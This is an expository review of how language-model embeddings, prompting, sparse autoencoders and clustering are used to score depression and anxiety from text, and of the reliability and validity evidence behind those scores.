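# Language-model representations as markers of psychological state in individuals and populations, and whether they are valid

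## What a language-based marker is, and what makes a measure valid

A language-based marker is a measurable feature of what a person writes or says that researchers take to indicate a psychological state, such as depression or anxiety. For decades these features were mostly word counts. Many now come from language models, the programs behind chatbots and web search, which turn text into long lists of numbers. Researchers use those numbers to score individuals and, by averaging, towns, regions and periods.

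In *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry*, Gu, Kjell and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers, mostly from Britain, "Over the last 2 weeks, have you been depressed or not?" Each person typed at least a paragraph in reply, and a language model converted the reply into 1,024 numbers. The researchers then used a formula, fitted to the answers of 963 earlier volunteers, to estimate the person's score on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, from those numbers. The 145 new volunteers also filled in the PHQ-9, and their estimated and actual scores correlated at r = .66, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The estimate accounts for a little under half of the variation in the questionnaire score.

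### Rating scales and the wish for something else

The PHQ-9 is a rating scale for depression, meaning a questionnaire with fixed answers. It lists nine symptoms, such as "little interest or pleasure in doing things", and the respondent marks how often each one occurred over the last two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The total ranges from 0 to 27. By convention, mild depression starts at 5, moderate at 10, moderately severe at 15 and severe at 20. The GAD-7 measures anxiety the same way with seven items. The BDI-II, another depression scale, has 21 items and includes statements for the absence of each symptom as well as its presence. Nobody can observe depression directly, so psychologists call it a construct, meaning the thing a test is intended to measure, and treat the answers as indirect signs of it.

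The common complaint that current assessment takes too long applies much more to interviews than to questionnaires. Gu and colleagues cite a survey in which clinicians in four countries reported a median assessment time of 60 minutes. Their 963 volunteers completed the PHQ-9 in a median of 47 seconds. Writing one paragraph about depression and another about worry took about four minutes, compared with 85 seconds for the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 together. A language-based measure therefore saves time only when it replaces an interview or uses text that already exists.

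The fixed answers are a better target for criticism. In *Beyond rating scales*, Kjell, Kjell and Schwartz (2023) asked 100 people "How are you feeling?" and then gave them a 20-item mood scale. Only 13 people had used any of the scale's words. The free answers also scored 4.8 times higher on an index of information, which rises as answers vary more from person to person. Kjell and colleagues acknowledge that the extra information may be unrelated to the construct, and later results from Gu and colleagues illustrate this. Picking five words from a list of 31 scored lower on the same index than the PHQ-9 (24 against 61), and paragraphs scored far higher (437). Yet the picked words tracked the PHQ-9 slightly better than the paragraphs did (.73 against .69).

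The more convincing argument is that the scales leave things out. When researchers asked patients which aspect of depression was hardest to live with, patients most often named mental pain. Neither the PHQ-9 nor the American diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, includes it.

Language-based markers can also be used for places and weeks with no data from questionnaires such as the PHQ-9. Plank, Zlomuzica and colleagues, in *From prediction to measurement*, add cases where giving a scale is impossible, such as people who have died and historical records. Low et al. (2024), in *Text Psychometrics*, mention public-health monitoring, for instance of how a pandemic affects different psychiatric groups over time.

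### From counting words to embeddings

The simplest way to turn text into a score is to count words. The best-known tool, LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), uses dictionaries to sort words into categories such as emotion, thinking and pronouns, and reports the share of a text that falls into each. In "I am tired and I blame myself", three of the seven words are first-person singular, or 43 per cent. Researchers have long treated heavy self-reference as a possible marker of distress, and still do. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) describes a model that detects anxiety in Reddit posts from 13 countable features. With self-reference features alone, it reached an F1 score of 87 per cent, which combines the share of anxious posts the model catches with the share of posts it flags that are anxious.

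Counting words ignores context, so a dictionary scores "great" in "My life is a great mess" as a good sign. Latent Semantic Analysis, an intermediate technique, gave each word a list of numbers that reflected its meaning, but it still ignored word order. In Gu and colleagues' summary, its correlations with rating scales were .34 to .72 when people answered with a few descriptive words, and only .19 to .49 when they wrote running text.

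Transformers, neural networks that weigh every word against the others around it, changed that. Google released the first widely adopted one, BERT, in 2018. In training, the program works through a large amount of text, predicting hidden words from the rest of the sentence and adjusting its internal numbers when it is wrong. When researchers re-analysed open answers of this kind with a transformer, the correlations for running text rose to between .61 and .74. *Natural language analyzed with AI-based transformers predict traditional subjective well-being measures* (Kjell, Sikström and colleagues, 2022) combined several answers per person and reported correlations close to the rating scales' own consistency, but those scales measured well-being, not illness.

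Chatbots made it possible to use prompting, in which the researcher asks the model for a rating. Researchers often lump word counts, embeddings and prompting together, although they can give different results on the same text. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* compares three ways of scoring the emotional tone of the same written answers: human raters, LIWC and a prompt that asked GPT-3.5 for ratings from 0 to 10. The GPT-3.5 scores correlated almost perfectly with the human ones (rank correlation .96), but tone is much easier to judge than illness.

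Kim, Imieye and Yin (2025), in *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings*, compared methods of detecting depression. Prompting GPT-4o separated depressive from other posts with 96 per cent accuracy, while models that used embeddings plus LIWC counts reached 88 to 91 per cent. But the non-depressive posts all came from a separate dataset on unrelated subjects, so some of that accuracy may come from telling topics apart. When the task was to sort posts into four grades of severity, a model fitted to embeddings of short summaries written by GPT-4o did best, at 58 per cent, and plain prompting did much worse.

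### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number, often 768 or 1,024. As Plank and colleagues stress, an arrow has meaning only through its position relative to others. For example, "sad" lies closer to "unhappy" than to "happy". A person can't look up what any single number means.

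The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows. For embeddings *a* and *b* one multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two arrows:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

In two dimensions, the arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5. The products of their matching coordinates add up to 24, so their cosine is 24/(5 × 5) = .96. The arrows (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Doubling (3, 4) to (6, 8) changes its length but not its direction, so the cosine between those two arrows is 1.

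Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, but "sad" and "happy" are not at opposite ends. Embeddings are learned from the contexts in which words appear, and both words fit into "I feel so ... today". An embedding also reflects topic, style and education, not only mood. Getting a depression score from it requires either a supervised model fitted to people's questionnaire scores or a construct vector, which is a direction built from the questionnaire's own items.

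### Reliability and the kinds of validity

Reliability is how consistent a measure is when researchers repeat it or compare its two halves. If a person's depression has not changed, their scores on Monday and Wednesday should agree. Gu and colleagues retested 122 people after two weeks. Their PHQ-9 scores correlated at .85, and the scores computed from paragraphs at .66. Some people's mood did change, but that affects both figures, so most of the gap must come from the paragraphs or the scoring. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026), which scores text against directions in embedding space, likewise reports that split-half consistency was markedly lower for running text than for chosen words and short phrases.

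A test is valid if it measures what its makers say it measures. *Evaluating the Construct Validity of Text Embeddings with Application to Survey Questions* (2022) gives the example of a survey question designed to detect depression that in fact measures anxiety. Such a question could give consistent results and still be invalid. Psychologists look for several kinds of evidence that a test is valid.

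Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct, so a depression score based on a paragraph someone wrote should be high when that person's PHQ-9 score is high. The .66 in the opening example is evidence of convergent validity. Prompted models can show it too. *Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression* (2024) reports correlations of .70 to .81 between GPT-4's judgements and both standard instruments and expert judgements.

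Discriminant validity means that a score tracks its own construct more closely than related ones, so a depression score should correlate more strongly with a depression questionnaire than with an anxiety questionnaire. This is hard to show because the two conditions often occur together. In Gu and colleagues' data, even the depression and anxiety questionnaires (the PHQ-9 and GAD-7) correlated at .82. Depression and anxiety scores computed from the same answers correlated at .93, making them nearly redundant. Scores from separate answers to separate questions correlated much less, at .51 to .68.

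Criterion validity is a measure's relation to something that matters outside the test. For example, people with high depression scores should more often have a clinician's diagnosis or sick leave for their mental health. In the same study, the paragraph-based score correlated at .32 with the number of mental-health visits in the past year, about the same as the PHQ-9 at .35. *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (2026) rates the study's convergent and criterion evidence as strong and calls discriminant validity an open question. "Strong" is generous for the criterion evidence, since neither score correlates closely with visits.

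A measure has content validity if it covers the whole construct. A depression score that responds to sad words but misses sleeplessness and lost appetite covers too little. Experts can check a questionnaire's coverage by reading its items, but a supervised model has only weights on numbers that have no meaning individually. Plank and colleagues therefore suggest that experts mark which symptoms appear in a set of texts, and that researchers then test whether the scores pick up each symptom.

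### Four uses of one score

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, issued jointly by three American bodies for educational research, psychology and educational measurement (AERA, APA and NCME), treats validity as a property of a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. By that standard, a depression score cannot be valid in general. Four uses of such a score are easy to confuse.

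Measuring a person's depression means estimating its severity, often to see whether treatment helps. This requires high reliability, because a therapist who sees a score fall by four points has to know whether the patient changed or the drop is measurement error.

Screening means flagging people for a closer look, so which side of the cutoff a person falls on matters more than their exact score. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* cites a pooled analysis of data from 44,503 participants, which compared the PHQ-9 questionnaire with clinical interviews. At a cutoff of 10, the PHQ-9 flagged 85 per cent of the people with major depression (a sensitivity of .85) and left 85 per cent of the others unflagged (a specificity of .85).

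Diagnosing means deciding which disorder a person has. A PHQ-9 total is not enough to decide this. For example, none of its nine items covers past episodes of mania, which would point to bipolar disorder.

Describing a population means estimating how common or severe depression is in a place, group or period. A population-level marker does this by averaging many people's scores. A good screening tool can still give a poor estimate. With the figures above, if 100 people in a town of 1,000 have depression, the PHQ-9 flags 85 of them and 135 of the 900 others. Counting flagged people then gives a prevalence of 22 per cent, when the true figure is 10 per cent. The false positives also lower the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition.

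### Three views

Much of the disagreement about language markers arises because people have different uses in mind. Kjell, Kjell and Schwartz want assessment to move from rating scales to people's own words, provided that researchers validate each model for its population and purpose. Plank and colleagues worry that gender, income and education affect how people write and are also associated with depression, so a model can predict a questionnaire score partly from those factors without isolating the psychological state itself. The two camps overlap, since Oscar Kjell is an author of both papers. Others do not seek precise scores for individuals but value the markers for measuring whole populations, where questionnaires are scarce and individual errors might cancel.

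The disagreements depend on evidence about whether scores follow the illness or the setting in which researchers collected the text, whether a given score means the same level of depression in every group (measurement invariance), and whether averaging cancels errors or keeps the ones that everybody in a region shares. It also matters whether language shifts early enough to give warning, and what happens to the people a model flags. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026) lists long-standing doubts about whether online traces represent psychological constructs at all and whether models carry over to new settings. It adds a less examined doubt about whether the text given to a model contains enough evidence for the particular claim somebody wants to make from it.

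## How a psychological score is read out of a language model

To get a depression score from an embedding, a researcher has to choose a rule that turns its 1,024 numbers into a single number, and that choice limits what the score can mean. The established rules are supervised models and construct vectors. Newer ones use features that a second network finds, or sort texts into groups. A researcher can also skip the embedding and ask a chatbot for ratings.

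### Fitting a model to questionnaire scores

The standard rule is a supervised model. Researchers collect texts from people who have also filled in a questionnaire, embed each text, and look for one weight per dimension so that the weighted sum comes close to each person's score. If $x_{id}$ is entry $d$ of person $i$'s embedding, the estimated score is

$$\hat y_i = b+\sum_d w_d\,x_{id}$$

The difficulty is the number of weights. Gu and colleagues had 963 people and 1,024 dimensions. With more weights than people, ordinary regression can usually reproduce every score in the data exactly, including whatever made somebody tick the wrong box that day, and it then does badly on the next person. Ridge regression discourages this by adding a charge for large weights. It minimises

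$$\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2+\alpha\sum_d w_d^2$$

When α is 0, this is ordinary regression. As α grows, the weights shrink and everyone's predicted score moves towards the average, so a ridge model tends to score the healthiest people too high and the most depressed too low. Plank and colleagues tried 100 values of α between 10 and 1,000,000 and kept the one that predicted best for people whose data were not used to fit the model.

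Researchers measure the model's accuracy on people it has not seen. In five-fold cross-validation, they split the sample into five groups, fit the model on four, predict the scores of the fifth, and rotate until everyone has a prediction from a model fitted without them. They must also choose α using only the four fitting groups, because otherwise information from the test group leaks into the model. Cross-validation keeps memorised noise from inflating the accuracy estimate, but quirks that the whole sample shares can still inflate it, since the held-out people answered the same question on the same website.

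Partial least squares deals with the surplus of dimensions differently. It looks for a direction along which the embeddings vary together with the questionnaire scores, and a model can then use nothing but each person's position on that line. Once the data are centred, the first such direction is proportional to

$$\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)\,x_i$$

This adds up everyone's embeddings, giving positive weights to people with above-average depression scores and negative weights to people with below-average scores. The result is roughly the difference between how the depressed people in this sample write and how the others write. Plank and colleagues kept only this one direction, hoping that a cruder model would work better on other texts.

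Nobody can interpret the weights directly, so researchers usually draw a word cloud of the words that turn up most in high-scoring and low-scoring texts. If "hopeless" and "tired" are on one side and "happy" is on the other, the model looks sensible. But researchers use transformers because meaning depends on how words combine, and a word cloud doesn't show the combinations. Plank and colleagues give the example of grammatical errors, which may reflect a person's schooling and would never show up in the cloud. A model could therefore rely heavily on education even if its word cloud looks sensible.

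### Building a direction from questionnaire items

A construct vector can be built without questionnaire scores. Teitelbaum and Simchon (2025), in *Neural text embeddings in psychological research*, compare three ways of building one. The most basic, distributed dictionary representation, averages the embeddings of a list of words, which turns something like a LIWC category into a point in embedding space. Contextualized construct representation uses whole questionnaire items instead of single words. Correlational anchored vectors, which Plank and colleagues treat as related to partial least squares, do use people's scores.

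The version with questionnaire items is the one researchers have applied to depression. They embed the $m$ items that describe symptoms, average them, and take the cosine between that average and a person's text $x$:

$$c=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}p_j,\qquad \text{score}(x)=\cos(x,c)$$

The trouble is that a questionnaire item is recognisable as a questionnaire item. Its embedding reflects a stiff first-person style as well as low mood, and Teitelbaum and Simchon call this unwanted part "questionnaire-ness". Their remedy is to anchor the vector. One also embeds the $n$ items $q_k$ that describe the symptom as absent, and subtracts their average from $c$:

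$$a=c-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}q_k$$

A two-dimensional toy example shows why this helps. Suppose dimension 1 is questionnaire style and dimension 2 is low mood. An item for a present symptom is at (0.8, 0.6) and its counterpart for an absent symptom is at (0.8, −0.6), so they differ only in mood. A gloomy diary entry is at (0.1, 0.9), and a formal text on a neutral topic is at (0.9, 0.1).

The items have length 1 and the two texts have length 0.906. The diary's dot product with the plain vector is 0.08 + 0.54 = 0.62, and dividing by 0.906 gives a cosine similarity of 0.68. The formal text's dot product is 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78, which gives 0.86, so the plain vector ranks the formal text as more depressed. The anchored vector is (0.8 − 0.8, 0.6 + 0.6) = (0, 1.2). Its style component is zero, so it ranks the diary as more depressed.

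| Text | Embedding | Cosine with plain vector | Cosine with anchored vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloomy diary entry | (0.1, 0.9) | .68 | .99 |
| Formal neutral text | (0.9, 0.1) | .86 | .11 |

Something similar happened in real data when Plank and colleagues scored 500 people's paragraphs about depression. With the plain vector, the cosines averaged .82 with a standard deviation of only .02, so nearly everyone's text resembled the questionnaire about equally. With the anchored vector, the average was .03 and the standard deviation .08, so the scores were four times as spread out. A cosine only ranks people until somebody calibrates it against a scale with known cutoffs, so a person at .82 isn't "82 per cent depressed".

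Anchoring needs items that describe the healthy end of the scale. The PHQ-9 has none, so Plank and colleagues built their vector from the BDI-II. Even in the BDI-II, sleep and appetite are hard to represent with a single vector, because a depressed person may sleep or eat either too much or too little. Plank and colleagues therefore rewrote those items to mention only a change in sleep or appetite.

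Subtraction removes only what the two sets of items have in common. Statements that a symptom is absent also tend to be pleasant, so the difference between the sets may partly reflect how good or bad the news is. A paragraph about a ruined holiday would then score as somewhat depressed. Dimension 2 was defined as low mood in the toy example, but the anchored vector in a real embedding is a mixture of a thousand numbers, so researchers have to test what it measures.

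*Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* uses the same subtraction with the sign reversed, so that high scores mean good mood, and replaces the cosine with a projection:

$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{x\cdot a}{\lVert a\rVert}$$

This score is how far the text's embedding extends along the line and, unlike the cosine, it isn't divided by the embedding's length. The study built its lines both from pairs of opposites such as "calm" and "anxious" and from full questionnaire items. The scores followed clinical scales closely when people had picked or written words and short phrases, and less well when one embedding represented a whole paragraph. Scoring each sentence separately and combining the results improved the match considerably. Averaging can still obscure a strong signal. If three sentences about a sister's visit, a pot of soup and despair score 0.1, 0 and −0.8, their mean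 is −0.23, and the despair nearly disappears. The study also tried keeping only the most extreme sentence, which gives −0.8 here, but with that rule a single very happy sentence scoring 0.9 would have replaced the despair.

People can read the definition behind a construct vector, so anyone can look at the 21 items of the BDI-II and argue about whether they describe depression. But the comparison between a text and those items is as opaque as any other use of embeddings. How well the vectors perform relative to supervised models depends on the text. On direct answers about depression, the anchored version came close to the supervised models.

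### Do item embeddings match people's answers?

Using a construct vector also requires that the language model place questionnaire items with similar meanings close together. Researchers can check this without collecting free text. They compute the cosine between the embeddings of every pair of items and compare it with the correlation between people's answers to the same pair. If "I have trouble sleeping" and "I get tired for no reason" are close together in embedding space, people who agree with one should tend to agree with the other.

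The similarity between two questionnaire items' embeddings partly matches how strongly people's answers to those items correlate. Joseph Kambeitz, Kai Vogeley and colleagues compared the two measures in established psychiatric questionnaires, using four datasets of 1,099 to 39,755 respondents. The measures correlated at .18 to .57, depending on the dataset. When the researchers trained a further model on the embeddings to predict how strongly two items go together, the correlation was .33 to .81. The University of Cologne's *Artificial intelligence can improve psychiatric diagnosis* presents the study as a way to find redundant questions. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) applies a similar method to a questionnaire about personal values.

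Milano, Pizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Semantics Analysis for Scale Development*, studied a harder case: a new 58-item scale for distress among university students, before any items had been removed. The cosines and the students' answers correlated at .57. The researchers then ran a factor analysis, which sorts items into groups that vary together, on the cosines alone. It produced six groups, which overlapped 64 per cent with the grouping based on students' answers. When tested on the answers of 367 students, the six groups fit as well as the original grouping, though both fell slightly short of the usual standard. The researchers needed the students' data to set one threshold, because cosines between items run higher than correlations between answers.

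The mismatches are more informative than the average. The embeddings missed demoralisation entirely. Students who endorse one of its items tend to endorse the others, but there is little shared wording among the items, which mention the future, the point of studying and the lack of any joy in university life. The embeddings instead grouped items about procrastinating, lying about exams and giving up too much free time. Milano and colleagues named this group "academic maladaptive coping" but warned against their own label because they had chosen it after seeing the items. The embeddings may have grouped these three items only because each describes a concrete action in the first person. The group's internal consistency was .60, compared with .82 or more for the other groups. Translation may also have contributed to the mismatches, because the students answered in Italian and the researchers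 embedded English versions.

Related conditions also have very similar embeddings. In Plank and colleagues' data, BDI-II items had an average cosine of .80 with one another and .77 with the anxiety and stress items of another scale. The difference is statistically clear but tiny, so a score built from those items starts with little basis for distinguishing depression from related conditions.

The partial match probably has two causes. People write about sleeplessness and exhaustion together because they suffer from them together, so a model trained on their writing picks up something about illness. But people may also answer two items alike because the items are worded alike, in which case the wording affects both the embeddings and the answers. *Language or Syndrome?* examines this for the general psychopathology factor, a tendency for people with one kind of symptom to report all the others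 too. Embeddings and the answers of 985 people gave similar clusters and a similar general factor, but the answers were more strongly associated with the respondents' mental-health histories. Agreement between embeddings and answers is therefore fairly weak evidence that an embedding captures the illness.

### Sparse autoencoders

A language model's internal numbers are hard to interpret because each one helps represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate these things. It converts the list of numbers into a longer list of features, then rebuilds the original list from those features. Training allows only a few features to be active for any one text, on the intuition that a single sentence touches on only a few of the many subjects found in a large collection of writing.

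Naming the features is a separate step. A common method is to show a language model some texts on which a feature is strongly active and some on which it isn't, and to ask what the first group has in common. The answer becomes the label. To check the label, researchers test whether a model given only that label can predict where the feature is active.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers have often used sparse autoencoders for the wrong job. They cite a comparison over 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a tweet was happy, in which a simple classifier on the internal numbers of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, did at least as well as one on the sparse features. This is because a reconstruction can't contain more information than the original, so anybody who already knows what to look for does better with the original. Peng and colleagues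 think sparse autoencoders are useful for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as which topics predict clicks on a headline. For depression, a sparse autoencoder is therefore unlikely to beat a plain supervised model at predicting PHQ-9 scores, but it might find a theme in patients' writing that the PHQ-9 leaves out.

Even a good label can mislead, because it describes the texts that activated a feature and leaves out similar texts that did not. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) took texts that activated a feature, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new ones with the same property, and counted how many of those activated it. Of 1,347 features with very readable meanings, most responded to more than half of the new texts, but 82 responded to half or fewer, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. In blind ratings, people judged the new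 texts that had failed to activate a feature to be nearly as good a match as real examples. Features in larger autoencoders were less sensitive on average. None of the features concerned mental health. If one labelled "hopelessness" had this problem, it might respond to "I have no future" but not to "nothing is ever going to change", and a clinician might wrongly conclude from the zero that the writer was not hopeless.

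### Onysk and Huys: reading symptoms from a model's internal numbers

The most thorough use of a sparse autoencoder on depression combines it with prompting. Onysk and Huys (2025), in *Internal narratives parameterise affective states*, asked 704 people eight open questions, one for each PHQ-9 item except the one about suicidal thoughts. People had 90 seconds to type at least 30 words per answer, and then filled in the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 and a second depression questionnaire, the SDS.

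In their first analysis, Onysk and Huys used only prompting. They gave a language model one open question, the person's answer and the matching PHQ-9 item, and had it choose one of four letters standing for answers from "not at all" to "nearly every day". For each item, they drew 50 responses from the model's probabilities for the four letters. Gemma2-9B did best of the five models they tried. Its item scores correlated with people's own scores at just under .6 for the weakest question and .78 for the best. The two-week retest correlations of PHQ-9 items are similar, from .55 to .73.

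When people reported no symptom, the model's score was on average about 0.55 too high on the item's scale of 0 to 3. This difference fell by about 0.39 with each point of severity, so at 3, where the error was largest, the score was roughly 0.6 too low. If those errors simply add up over eight items, somebody who ticked "not at all" throughout gets a total of about 4, just below the cutoff for mild depression, and somebody at the maximum of 24 gets about 19, just below the cutoff for severe. Onysk and Huys suggest that people without a symptom seldom write that they don't have it, which leaves the model with too little evidence for a zero. The scale must also be part of the cause, because a score can't fall below 0 or rise above 3, so any uncertainty at either end pushes the average inwards.

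Onysk and Huys also tested whether an answer about one symptom could predict others. The model had to fill in every item of all three questionnaires from a single answer, such as one about sleep. The predicted totals, averaged over the eight answers, correlated with people's own totals at .75 to .87, and the predicted scores reproduced most of the pattern of which symptoms occur together. Weaker models didn't reproduce it. Onysk and Huys take the match as evidence of construct validity, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. A model trained on much writing about depression will link tiredness with low mood whoever is answering, so the pattern may come as much from the model's general knowledge as from the 704 people.

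The autoencoder came next. For 707 people, Onysk and Huys extracted Gemma's internal numbers at the point just after each answer and averaged them over the eight questions, giving one list $h$ per person and layer. Their network computes

$$s=\mathrm{ReLU}\big((h-b_{dec})W\big),\qquad \hat h=sW^{\top}+b_{dec},\qquad \hat y=sP+b_{proj}$$

Here $s$ is the list of sparse features, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The features have to do two jobs: rebuild the original list ($\hat h$) and predict the person's nine PHQ-9 answers ($\hat y$). The training minimises

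$$\lVert\hat h-h\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert s\rVert_1+\lVert\hat y-y\rVert^2+\tfrac{1}{9}\Big(\sum_j\hat y_j-\sum_j y_j\Big)^2$$

The terms penalise, in order, a bad reconstruction, too many active features, wrong item scores and a wrong total. The last two make the autoencoder supervised. They also supply readable names, since the nine outputs are the nine PHQ-9 items, so nobody has to guess a label for each feature. However, the features then depend on the questionnaire, just as a ridge model does. Onysk and Huys fitted the network on 70 per cent of the people and used 15 per cent to choose its settings and 15 per cent to test it, so they had data from only about 495 people to determine thousands of features. On the test group, the network's item predictions were nearly as good as those from prompting for some questions and worse for others.

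They then tried steering the model. For each PHQ-9 item, they calculated a small change in the features that would raise that item alone by one unit, rebuilt Gemma's internal numbers from the altered features, and pushed the model's actual numbers in that direction just before it chose a letter. Its answers to most questions moved as intended, towards more severe or milder symptoms, though by differing amounts. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the directions influence how the model fills in the questionnaire, but it doesn't establish that they correspond to anything in the person who wrote the text.

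The second study, with 553 people, partly tested this. Each person listened to four diary entries based on the first study's answers, taken from either the low-mood extreme or the opposite one. They retyped the entries and wrote a 100-word continuation in the same spirit, and about half of them drew on similar situations in their own lives. Afterwards, those in the low-mood group felt less happy and recalled gloomier words from a list. They also rated their depressed mood over the past two weeks slightly higher, though the difference only just reached statistical significance. This suggests that a few minutes of writing can also shift scores on the rating scale.

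The autoencoder's scores clearly separated the two sets of diaries, which was almost guaranteed because the instructions told people how gloomy to be. People who wrote more severe diaries also changed more in their own mood, recall and ratings. Onysk and Huys pooled the two groups for this analysis, so some of the link may only reflect that the low-mood group both wrote gloomier texts and felt worse. At the end, everyone was asked to redescribe their own mood and energy in a positive light, and the scores improved by about the same amount in both groups, so they followed what people wrote even when people were writing to instructions.

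Onysk and Huys acknowledge that they induced only one kind of mood, so they can't say whether the features are specific to depression. They also point out that people with the most severe depression may lack the energy to write the answers.

### Clusters with written labels

Clustering groups texts before using any psychological score. *Interpretable Topic Modeling of Spontaneous Speech in Depression Using Large Language Models*, by Cortal, Guessoum and colleagues, applied it to automatic transcripts of recorded speech. An embedding model converted each transcript into 4,096 numbers, and an algorithm called UMAP compressed these to five while trying to keep neighbouring transcripts together. A second algorithm, HDBSCAN, looked for dense groups and set aside the transcripts that fitted nowhere. For each group, a language model received 30 randomly chosen transcripts and described what they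 had in common. The researchers then tested whether the groups differed in questionnaire scores or diagnoses, and in three of the four cohorts they clearly did.

The model describes each group of answers in a sentence or two, which is far more informative than a list of keywords. One group of answers about sleep came largely from older people who got up at night to urinate, and a keyword count would have put them with the anxious insomniacs. The model was not given the clinical scores, so it could not tailor its descriptions to fit them. But each description covers a whole group and may be wrong about any one member.

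The groups also depend on the method used to compress the embeddings. When Cortal and colleagues replaced UMAP with other methods, the links with clinical scores weakened. They reasonably see this as a reason to prefer UMAP, but it also means that the groups partly reflect the choice of method. A psychiatrist among the researchers checked that the descriptions were coherent, but nobody checked them against independent clinical judgements of the same people.

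### Prompting for separate ratings

The main alternative to embeddings is to have a chatbot-style model rate a text and to use the ratings directly. In *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, Lee, Han and Woo (2026) split the assessment into 23 questions. They used transcripts of interviews in which a virtual interviewer asked Americans, some of them veterans, about their lives and symptoms. For each transcript, they asked LLaMA 3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, one question at a time and accepted only a number from 0 ("Not at all") to 10 ("Extremely").

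Eight of the 23 questions followed the items of the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the item on suicidal thoughts. Five were about the person's language, such as how negative it was or how much they talked about themselves. The other ten covered cognitive distortions, the habits of thought that cognitive therapy tries to correct, such as treating one bad grade as proof of failure. An ordinary linear regression, fitted on 140 interviews, combined the 23 ratings into an estimated PHQ-8 score.

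On 46 new interviews, the estimate was off by an average of 2.91 points on a scale of 0 to 24. On another 86, in which a computer ran Ellie without a human operator, the average error was 2.86. Asking the model for one overall severity rating, calibrated the same way, gave errors of 3.51 and 3.87, so splitting the question helped. Ratings on irrelevant matters such as musical taste gave errors above 5, which is roughly how well one can do knowing almost nothing. An error of nearly 3 points is still more than half the width of a severity band on the PHQ scales. The wording of the prompt also mattered somewhat, since paraphrasing it raised the errors to 3.22 and 3.31.

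This method is the easiest to interpret, because each number that enters the regression is a rating on a specific question. The opaque step comes earlier, when the model turns a transcript into a rating. Lee and colleagues compared 12 of the 23 ratings with either the person's own PHQ-8 answers or LIWC word counts, and ten correlated significantly. The rating for slowed or restless movement didn't, which is unsurprising because a transcript contains little evidence of movement. The rating for self-focused language was 8 for 137 of the 140 people, so it hardly distinguished anyone, although word counts do pick up differences in self-focused language.

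To show what drives the estimates, Lee and colleagues report how strongly each rating correlates with the final score. Depressed mood has the strongest correlation, at .89. "Mental filter", the habit of dwelling on the negative, reaches .82, and 20 of the 23 ratings correlate significantly. But the ratings rise and fall together, so a rating can correlate with the final score while contributing almost nothing of its own, and a high mental-filter rating may only mean that the person sounded negative. Lee and colleagues had no independent measure of any of the ten cognitive distortions. A clinician can easily understand the label "mental filter", but nobody has yet shown that the rating measures mental filtering.

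## The case that language can match or replace questionnaires

The psychologist Oscar Kjell of Lund University, the computer scientist Andrew Schwartz and their colleagues make the most ambitious claim for these scores, that they can serve the same purpose as a rating scale and eventually replace it.

A questionnaire item offers a few steps along one scale. Kjell and colleagues argued in their 2023 review that ordinary language can express greater extremes, finer distinctions and several feelings at once. It also lets a person mention something the questionnaire's designers didn't anticipate. A PHQ-9 total of 14 tells a clinician roughly how severe a depression is. Kjell and colleagues give the example of a patient who feels trapped at work and puts on a brave face for the family, details that also give the clinician something to discuss. Gu and colleagues add that a written answer often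 shows whether the person misunderstood the question or wasn't trying, which is harder to see from ticked boxes.

These advantages matter little if the scores are inaccurate, as they often were before transformers. The central claim is that scores from people's own words now agree with rating scales almost as well as the scales agree with themselves.

### The ceiling on agreement

Two imperfect measures can't agree perfectly, even if they measure exactly the same thing. Suppose a score $X$ is the sum of a person's true level $T_X$ and a random error $E_X$. Reliability is then the share of the variation in $X$ that comes from true levels:

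$$X=T_X+E_X,\qquad r_{XX}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(T_X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

A second measure $Y$ has its own true levels, errors and reliability $r_{YY}$. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true levels, they make both sets of scores more spread out without making them vary together. The observed correlation therefore shrinks:

$$r_{XY}=\rho\,\sqrt{r_{XX}\,r_{YY}}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the true levels. It can't exceed 1, so the highest observable correlation is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If a questionnaire has a reliability of .84 and a text score .90, the highest observable correlation is √(.84 × .90) = .87. An observed correlation of .70 then corresponds to a correlation of .70/.87, or about .80, between the true levels. The psychologist Charles Spearman published this correction for unreliability in 1904.

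The corrected figure applies only to error-free measures, which nobody has. It helps determine whether the text and the questionnaire reflect the same thing, but a clinician assessing one patient has to work with the uncorrected .70.

A 2022 study of well-being by Kjell and colleagues made the ceiling argument prominent. The 608 American participants answered one question about harmony in their lives and another about satisfaction, using ten descriptive words and a short text for each. Models fitted to BERT embeddings of all four answers predicted scores on a five-item harmony scale at r = .85 and on a satisfaction scale at r = .80. An older technique, Latent Semantic Analysis, had reached .75 and .72 from the descriptive words alone. Because the scales' reliabilities were between .71 and .84, the researchers concluded that their predictions were approaching the theoretical limit.

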